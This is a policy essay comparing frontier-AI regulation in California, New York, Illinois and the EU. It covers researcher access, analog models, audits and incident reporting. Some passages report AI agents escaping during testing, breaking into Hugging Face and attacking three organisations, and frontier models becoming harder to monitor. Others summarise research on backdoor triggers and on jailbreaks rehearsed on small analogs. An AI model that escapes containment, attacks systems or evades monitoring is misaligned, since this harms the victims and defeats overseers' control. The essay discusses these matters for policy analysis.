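The state can impose duties on companies at little cost to itself, but it must fund a computing cluster every year. SB 53's disclosure duties therefore took effect in January 2026, while CalCompute was delayed. A public cluster also doesn't need to be part of a safety law. In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would lead a new operations centre for the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing and data (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). Some California colleges are also setting up their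 own AI data centres (Echelman, 2026, *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*).

### Access to closed models

Regulation has a clearer advantage where researchers need something only the developer can give them, such as its test results. SB 1047 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If a law also required developers to publish their methods, a university could run the same test on another model or find a mistake in the test. Some details would have to stay secret, since a good test of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons contains questions that a weapon maker would want answered.

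Researchers also need permission to test models. Testing whether a hosted model's safeguards work requires attacking them, which developers' terms of use often forbid. The developer could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Many researchers have therefore asked for a "safe harbour" to protect people who test a model in good faith and tell the developer privately about any serious weakness before publishing it.

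Barring developers from suspending researchers' accounts would cost the state almost nothing. But researchers and criminals may send a model the same requests, and a developer that had to leave every suspicious account open could miss a real attack. Researchers could register in advance, although a developer that kept the register might leave out its critics. It would be better for a university or a public agency to keep it.

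Legal protection does not help researchers who cannot get access to the model. Outsiders who wanted to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview had this problem. A rule that delayed releases would make it more common unless the rule also gave some independent researchers access during the delay. These researchers would often need more than the ability to ask the model questions, such as a version without safeguards or a view of its internal workings. Each kind of access makes theft or misuse more likely, so the developer could reasonably ask to supervise the work on its own premises.

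### Paying for independent tests

A law that requires outside audits, as SB 1047 would have, creates paid work for people who test models. This could support more researchers than a grant programme, and for longer. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may not want to lose the contract. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) warns that the private verification organisations in recent congressional proposals could become "rubber stamps" for this reason. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that a public body would use to hire auditors.

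The government can also do the testing itself. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Its budget is about $15 million, which Sexton considers too little to assess models systematically. Sexton wants Congress to authorise at least $100 million a year, a figure that the America First Policy Institute and the original draft of the Great American AI Act also proposed.

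A single set of long tasks could use up more than a tenth of CAISI's present $15 million budget. Suppose CAISI wants to compare a model with skilled people on 200 tasks, has three people attempt each one, and pays them $100 an hour for 27 hours per attempt. The human attempts alone would cost about $1.6 million.

Outside researchers would benefit from a larger CAISI only if it shared what it learned. Britain's AI Security Institute published its evaluation of Mythos Preview, including the weaknesses of the simulated network it used, so others could judge how much weight to give the result. CAISI could do the same for much of its work, though not for tests that draw on classified information.

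### Small "analog" models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a way for outsiders to study closed models without getting access to them. A company that released a frontier model would also have to publish a much smaller "analog" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, or 5 to 50 billion for a trillion-parameter model. The company would train the analog on the same data and then teach it to imitate the large model (distillation). It would have to publish the analog's weights within one to three months of the main release, along with its training scripts or equivalent documentation. A company that refused could face fines or a suspension of its future releases.

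The proposal depends on whether a remedy developed on a small model also works on a large one. Most of the direct evidence concerns steering vectors. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and researchers can add another list, called a steering vector, to make some behaviour more or less likely.

In one experiment, researchers studied models with a hidden trigger that reliably set off bad behaviour. They found a vector that almost stopped this behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then trained a small network to translate the vector for models with 1.5 and 3 billion. In these larger models, the translated vector reduced how often the trigger worked from nearly every time to less than 5% of the time. Another group moved seven vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made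 for that model. Each experiment cost less than $80 in computing.

These are encouraging results, but the larger model never had more than about eight times as many parameters as the smaller one. Under the proposal it would have 20 to 200 times as many. The researchers also knew about the trigger in advance. They showed that a remedy for a known fault can carry over, which is easier than using a small model to discover an unknown fault in a large one. (All four authors of the proposal work at the AI company Martian, and one of them co-wrote the trigger experiment.)

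A small model may not have the fault at all. Even Claude Opus 4.6 could rarely exploit the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview exploited reliably. An analog a fiftieth the size of Mythos would probably have failed as well, and its failure would have badly misled anyone who took it as evidence about Mythos. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models and call for more research on the question.

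When findings from the analog carry over to the hosted model, attacks may too. A criminal could practise jailbreaks on the analog unobserved before trying them on the hosted model. Upadhyay and colleagues propose that, before publishing the analog, the developer check whether attacks carry over, but the check could not rule out jailbreaks that nobody had thought of yet.

They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. The percentage relies on a 2023 figure for frontier training, and the estimate looks too low for what they propose. They note that the cost of training on the same data should rise in proportion to a model's size. An analog with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters would then need roughly the same share of the computing, which is $500,000 to $5 million for a model that cost $100 million. Sharing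 the data and software with the main project saves staff time but little of the computing cost, though a frontier developer could still easily afford it.

The analog would arrive after the main model, so it could not help anyone decide whether to release that model. It would be more useful for developing methods that researchers could later try on large models. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary year, which would show whether this works before a law required it.

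### Whether regulation would harm research

Researchers at the University of California (UC) and Caltech wrote open letters against SB 1047, even though UC was the intended host of CalCompute. Many academics worried mainly that the threat of lawsuits might stop companies from publishing open-weight models. They thought a public cluster would do little to make up for that loss, because researchers would have fewer good models to run on it. Fei-Fei Li had made a similar argument. After the veto, Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI claimed in a letter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, that open source had come closer to "a major blow" than many people realised.

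Academics were divided, though. The signatories of the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* had different views of the bill and its risks, but all wanted Newsom to sign it. The bill's sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers as supporters, according to a press release quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Because the bill was vetoed, the fear about open models was never tested. Requiring developers to release small open analogs of their large models would partly address that fear by guaranteeing researchers a supply of them, but they would not replace a large open model.

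Critics of such laws also worry that compliance will take up researchers' time. SB 1047 would have directly affected few universities, since few could afford to train or fine-tune a model on the scale it covered. The extra work would have fallen on safety researchers inside the companies. If a company has 50 of them and each spends one day a week on paperwork for the state, it loses the work of ten people. Some of that paperwork, such as recording a test so that others can repeat it, is part of doing research properly, but redacting documents for publication and preparing for auditors are not. SB 53, which has lighter requirements, has applied since January 2026, so the companies could now measure how much of their researchers' time it takes.

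## The European Union's AI Act: risk assessment before a model goes on the market

The European Union already has rules in force similar to those Newsom vetoed in California. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the developer of a very capable model to assess and reduce the model's dangers before putting it on the European market. The developer doesn't need official approval to release the model. But the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can demand documents, test the model and fine the company even if nobody has been hurt.

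### Models with "systemic risk"

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those whose abilities could do large-scale damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. That threshold is a tenth of the figure in SB 1047, so a Claude model too small for SB 1047 could still fall under the European rules. A company with 100,000 GPUs of the speed assumed earlier would pass it in about three days. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate smaller models that it considers dangerous. CSIS points out that the EU also counts more kinds of harm than the American state laws do, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

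Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are building such a model. With Claude Mythos Preview, a regulator would first have had to find out that the model existed, and the notification requirement partly solves that problem.

According to CSET, the developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against hacking and theft. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore owe €900 million, whereas SB 1047 would have capped the first penalty at $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

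### From a list of risks to a release decision

The Act doesn't explain how to carry out these duties, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter on safety and security. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung and Marta Ziosi, who led two papers discussed earlier. Companies may choose another way to comply, but those that sign the code can expect less paperwork. CSET describes this as a "presumption of conformity", but according to the code, following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has obeyed the Act.

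A developer that signs first writes a safety framework, which sets out how much risk it will accept, what precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, and when it expects them to reach the next level of danger. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The developer also runs lighter tests along the way, for example whenever training passes a certain amount of computing.

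The full assessment comes before release. Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The company must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks its model might pose. For each risk, it writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to shut down a hospital.

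The company then analyses each risk by studying past incidents and forecasts, testing the model, working out how an attack might unfold, and estimating how likely and how bad it would be. The code normally calls for independent outside evaluators too, although the Act does not. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

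Next, the company compares the result with the limits in its framework, leaving a safety margin for anything the tests may have missed. For example, it might have decided not to release a model that could break into a business network unaided unless safeguards stopped almost every request to do so. If the safeguards fail one time in five, the company has to improve them or limit access, and then assess the risk again. It may release the model only once it judges the risk acceptable.

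Finally, the company writes a model report that gives the test results, justifies the decision to release, and describes what would make that justification fail. The AI Office must have the report by the time of release, although a company acting in good faith can send a shorter version first and the rest within 15 business days. The company doesn't wait for an answer before releasing the model, so people may already be using it if officials disagree with the report.

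The code's weak point is that it doesn't define "acceptable" risk. Developers must write down measurable limits, but they choose those limits themselves. Two companies could test equally dangerous models, apply different limits and reach opposite decisions, and both could have followed the code. But officials would have struggled to choose a limit too, and Ziosi and colleagues later listed how to determine acceptable risk among the field's open problems. Written limits do at least make it harder for a company to invent its standard after seeing the results.

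### Who signed the code

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI had committed to signing the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*, an online summary of its drafting. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rules on copyright. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have now signed.

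Meta refused to sign the code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

Some signatories shared part of this concern. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced that Google would sign but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe, especially if they delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets. Google's signature is therefore weak evidence that it thought the rules were good. It may have preferred following known steps to arguing with the AI Office about what the Act required.

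### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, both for models and for "high-risk" uses of AI such as recruitment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, gave them much of what they wanted for high-risk uses by postponing those dates, but it did not change the timetable for models.

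| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce them | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Duties for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
| High-risk AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

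Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more responsibility for products that companies build on their own models.

The Commission still prefers to start by talking to developers. It has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them since 2025, and says it will use its legal powers when these are not enough. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials may ask for a model's weights, its source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. They can also require the developer to switch off logging so that it cannot see how they tested the model. A company facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

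The same regulation gives the Commission an emergency power to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. However, it needs some initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A developer that had followed every step in the code would presumably argue that it had complied. The Commission could answer that the Act requires developers to reduce the risk, and that a developer whose assessment badly underestimated the danger had not done so. This power is useful for an open-weight model only before release.

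Few people are available to do this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. A study by the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Omnibus calls for "adequate" resources, subject to the usual budget negotiations.

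On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with the most advanced models received extra questions about their systemic-risk duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator, had found its approach "very cooperative" until then.

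### The agents that escaped during testing

The first serious dispute concerns the hacks of summer 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

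Both companies then voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The office later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

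In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this exemption protects both companies. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but although the agents acted in the real world, their developers had not meant to test them there. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested treating the escapes instead as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code gives this some support, because its signatories accept that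 they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release. But a company's promise in a voluntary code may not be enough to extend the law.

The result matters because the rule centres on release. If the lawyers are right, a developer could run a dangerous agent inside the company for months with few duties under the Act, then carry out an excellent assessment the day before launch. Under the Commission's reading, officials could question almost any experiment on a frontier model, and developers might avoid risky but informative tests.

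Incident reporting has a similar problem. The Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI *system* that leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as a death, damage to critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. This definition works reasonably well for a faulty medical device but is awkward for a model, which may be inside thousands of other companies' products, where its developer sees little of what happens. If a criminal used a model to write one of the emails in an attack on a hospital, it would be hard to say whether the model had failed, and the developer might never find out.

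The definition also requires harm, so a model that tried to escape and failed would probably not count. The code partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself to an outside system. Signatories must also consider near misses when they look for risks. For companies that did not sign the code, only the Act's definition applies.

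### The case for the Act, and its cost to Europe

Supporters value the Act because it turns companies' promises into legal duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, argues that good rules build the trust that innovation needs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The AI Frontiers commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expected the code to make companies' practices safer by giving them concrete standards. A more basic argument is that officials who answer to the public can now see how a company justified a risk it imposed on everyone else.

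Some supporters think the Act relies too much on companies' own claims. In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged European leaders to enforce it fully. They pointed out that its most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to independently check claims about test results and computing. This is a fair criticism of the model report, since 36 people cannot repeat many of its tests.

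Companies object most often to legal uncertainty. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* found that the standards and guidance needed to apply the Act were progressing slowly. According to the Omnibus, late standards made the burden heavier than expected. Most of these problems concerned high-risk systems, however, and developers of frontier models have had a detailed code since July 2025. They still do not know how officials will judge their compliance. Fixed numerical limits would be clearer but would soon be out of date, while under a flexible standard a company may learn what the law required only when the Commission opens a case.

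Others think Europe lacks the leverage to make demands, because most of the leading models come from the United States or China. An American developer that found the rules too troublesome could leave the EU out of a launch, and European businesses would then have older tools than their competitors. The few European developers would not have the option of skipping their home market. On the other hand, because Europe has so few developers, foreign companies pay most of the cost of compliance, while Europeans share the risk wherever a model was built. Developers also need to earn back what they spent on training, so abandoning a large, rich market would be expensive.

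### Whether Europeans have had to wait

Some AI products have reached Europeans late. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after Britain and the United States, because the Irish data protection authority had raised privacy questions. In 2024 Apple delayed its iPhone AI features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. That July, Meta decided not to offer its next image-handling Llama models in the EU, citing an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its regulatory dispute at the time was mainly about using Facebook and Instagram posts as training data.

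All these cases came before the AI Act's duties for models took effect in August 2025. The companies might have been preparing for the Act, but they were arguing about other laws. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 but not in the EU until early 2025. The first launch also left out Britain and Switzerland, where the Act doesn't apply. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5 to Europeans and Americans together on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties took effect.

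One launch is weak evidence, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone at the time. A better test would compare release dates in the EU and Britain since August 2026, because they have similar privacy laws but only the EU has the Act. This comparison would still miss the delay if a developer held a model back everywhere to finish its European paperwork.

American decisions caused the best-documented European wait for a model in 2026, the wait for Anthropic's Mythos. In April, Anthropic gave access to partners it chose, and in June the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using the model. Anthropic did offer access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe.

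It is even harder to tell whether the Act has changed a release. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because good safeguards were lacking, not because of European law. The Commission says its dialogues are meant to improve how companies assess and reduce risk, but it holds them in private and has not connected this aim to any particular model. If an official's question led a developer to add a safeguard or delay a release by two weeks, the evidence would be in the unredacted model report, which the public doesn't see.

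## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish on their websites some of their reasons for releasing a model. In Europe, the AI Office can read those reasons, but the public mostly cannot. Under both the state and European rules, developers don't need permission to release a model, and they largely decide for themselves what counts as safe enough.

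### Why legislators turned to disclosure

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He then appointed a group of experts to propose one. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out its advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

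Anyone writing rules for frontier models in 2025 had little evidence, and the companies held most of it. A law based on guesses could require the wrong tests for years, but a disaster could happen while lawmakers waited for better evidence. The experts recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would choose and publish their own precautions, while the state collected incident reports, protected whistleblowers and checked the companies' claims. The experts cited the tobacco and oil industries, which had evidence of harm long before the public did.

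On this argument, disclosure is partly a way to find out what a stricter law should require. Some supporters instead like disclosure laws because they are not strict. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, for example, argues that SB 53 is better than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047 because SB 53 leaves companies room to experiment.

Senator Wiener also needed a bill that Newsom would sign. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has no ban on unreasonably risky releases, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its approach "very light-touch". According to the law firm Mintz (2025), leading AI companies did not publicly oppose it, and some supported it. Amendments in the legislature weakened the bill further. Earlier drafts let the attorney general update its definitions, but the final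 text only lets a state department recommend changes to legislators.

### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025).

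Such a company must publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights from theft and responds to incidents. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessment results, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains. The company may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

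New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. The New York details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois details come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
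| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Reporting required |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

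SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, so it did not require Anthropic to publish a report before releasing most of its 2026 Claude models.

### What New York's law lost

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, it would have required developers to have "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion of damage. The bill would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment noted at the time. Fines could have reached $30 million.

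Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it to be more like California's law. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and greatly reduced the fine.

Critics had objected to the original version for much the same reasons they objected to SB 1047. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, whose arguments the Institute's commentary answers, found words such as "appropriate" too vague and expected the attorney general to have too few staff to enforce the law well. He also thought the fines might be too small to matter to the largest companies. The amendments removed much of the vagueness but made the problem with the fines worse. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The hypothetical firm described earlier stood to gain $300 million by releasing its model three months early, so a fine of that size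 would hardly have affected its decision.

New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents and has opened a register of the developers its law covers.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 sets few safety standards itself, but it holds a company to the standards in the company's own framework. Suppose a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new frontier model before release, and the company skips the test to beat a competitor. The attorney general can seek a fine for breaking that promise. Claiming to have followed the framework would be a second violation, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

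The legislature found that not all developers were voluntarily providing reporting that was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, according to the law's findings as reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026).

Supporters of these laws expect customers, employees and researchers to do much of the checking. A hospital choosing between two models can see which developer tests for more dangers. An employee who knows that a test never happened can check whether the company had promised it. Researchers can compare companies' frameworks, and a regulator can learn which precautions are already normal in the industry before requiring them of everyone.

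SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, where the European rules are weakest. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from such use, normally every quarter. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have little reason to mislead in these reports, because regulators could later hold their published frameworks against them. It also concedes that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since allowed some checking by giving METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment, although SB 53 did not require them to.

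Employees are probably best placed to notice when a developer breaks a promise, but California's AI law protects fewer of them than its publicity suggested. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who saw that a safety test had been faked might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

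### Whether companies should write their own standards

The most common criticism of SB 53 is that a company can comply with it by promising very little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

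Enforcing promises may also discourage companies from making specific ones. If a developer promises to withhold any model that succeeds on more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, a violation is easy to identify. Promising only "appropriate" precautions makes prosecution much less likely but tells the public less. A minimum standard in the law would prevent this, but legislators would have to choose that standard, and they turned to disclosure because that choice was difficult.

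An early dispute concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026, critics alleged that the company had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required. *They asked for regulation*, a post on the anonymous blog Controlplane Labs, repeats the allegation. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that it did not think this model could, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. To settle the dispute, a court would have had to interpret a sentence that OpenAI had written about itself and could rewrite.

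The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could be expensive to prepare and could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. The right to redact largely addresses the concern about exposure, but each redaction leaves outsiders with less information to compare.

### How companies have changed their promises

A company can change a commitment it finds inconvenient, but SB 53 requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how well companies explain such changes. It uses the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks to track 710 commitments across twelve revisions.

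Companies had published some explanation for eight of these revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 64% of the changes, the company's explanation did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, it gave no hint of the change. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one of its danger levels as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. A later version dropped the figure and the dates, and the announcement described the levels as "sharpened".

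When companies altered an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document about 75% of the time. They were also less likely to explain a weakening clearly than a strengthening. The 75% figure makes the frameworks look worse than they are, however, because it leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. If these count too, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all changes. (A third of the new commitments came from a single revision by Meta.)

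The share of poorly explained changes was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect. Zhu used Claude models for much of the sorting, and nobody else independently checked it by hand. When Zhu had other Claude models sort a sample again, they often disagreed about whether an explanation was clear or only partial, but the overall results changed little.

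Zhu recommends that the law require a list of every material change and the direction of each. Anthropic has come closest, publishing marked-up copies of five of the seven revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. But it did not publish one for the largest revision, adopted in February 2026, and its explanation of that revision did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

### What SB 53's first year showed

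Companies have changed some of their documents to fit the law. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework, and its promise to justify changes follows the statute almost word for word. Anthropic has issued four versions since December 2025 but has removed the first three from its website, so outsiders cannot check its list of changes against the old texts.

xAI's compliance looks more doubtful. Zhu found no explanation of any kind for the version of its framework published in June 2026, which made 44 material changes and weakened 24 commitments. SB 53 requires a justification for any "material modification". Since the law doesn't define that term, xAI could argue that its changes did not qualify, though 44 of them would make this a difficult argument.

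California's SB 53 performed worst when an incident happened. In October 2025, Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* gave an AI model starting a cyberattack on its own as an example of an incident that developers must report within 24 hours. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and state officials decided the law did not require a report. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. New York's 72-hour deadline would make no difference if the definition excludes the incident.

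It is difficult to tell how well the state has enforced the law because incident reports are confidential and its first anonymised summary of them is not due until January 2027.

Two long studies appeared towards the end of the first year. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, is mainly a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It treats some basic questions as unsettled, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It recommends that California build up independent testing, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

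Several people involved in the study have since moved to organisations with an interest in the law. One writer now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is at Anthropic. Cuéllar also helped lead the expert group whose approach the study assesses. These ties make the study less independent than an outside audit of the law would be, though they don't make it wrong.

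John Bailey compares the three states' laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He agrees with the Carnegie writers that compulsory transparency is a good place to start, but his reason is that AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". If that is the main objection to stricter rules, it will remain as long as AI keeps advancing quickly, and disclosure might be the best a legislature can do. The Carnegie writers are more concerned that governments lack evidence. They expect SB 53 to produce some, and say the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

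The Hugging Face case is awkward for the Carnegie position because a law meant to gather evidence about AI risks did not require a report of one of the year's most informative incidents. Widening the law's definition of a reportable incident can fix that. Bailey's position is harder to reconcile with Zhu's results, since companies' own standards also change quickly, and readers often cannot tell how they have changed.

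### California's auditing laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws meant to help with verification. Neither law requires AI developers to hire an auditor, although CBS News' headline was *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations, private bodies that check a developer's models and safety practices if the developer chooses to use them. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the attraction is that if someone later sues the developer over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability. This gives developers a reason to volunteer if they expect to pass, but those that expect to fail can avoid the audit. The criteria for approving these organisations are due by May 2027.

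California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. The state must set up a public register of auditors by January 2029, and after that only those on it may carry out audits needed for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Auditors will also have to meet standards of independence. By January 2029, Illinois will have had a year of compulsory audits, possibly by firms that California has not yet registered.

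Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to carry them out faster and to consider compulsory verification, auditors working inside AI companies, and wider incident reporting. That order led to his administration's November recommendations, which require new legislation. California laws usually take effect the January after they pass.

### Whether the states should give way to one federal rule

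OpenAI supported both auditing laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would create its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. Others make the same complaint about state AI laws in general. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and argues for a single federal law that overrides them. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares the states to the many tollbooths that slowed medieval shipping on the Rhine.

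So far, complying with all three states' laws places little burden on frontier developers. A company can write one framework and publish it for all three states. It can meet both New York's and California's deadlines by reporting imminent dangers within 24 hours and other incidents within 72 hours. The laws mainly affect companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford lawyers to review all three statutes.

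The burden would grow if the laws diverged. If California defined an incident more broadly than New York, a company would need to assess each incident twice. If every state kept its own register of auditors, California might not accept an audit that satisfied Illinois, and the company would have to pay for another. A political objection is that developers usually release the same model across the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there.

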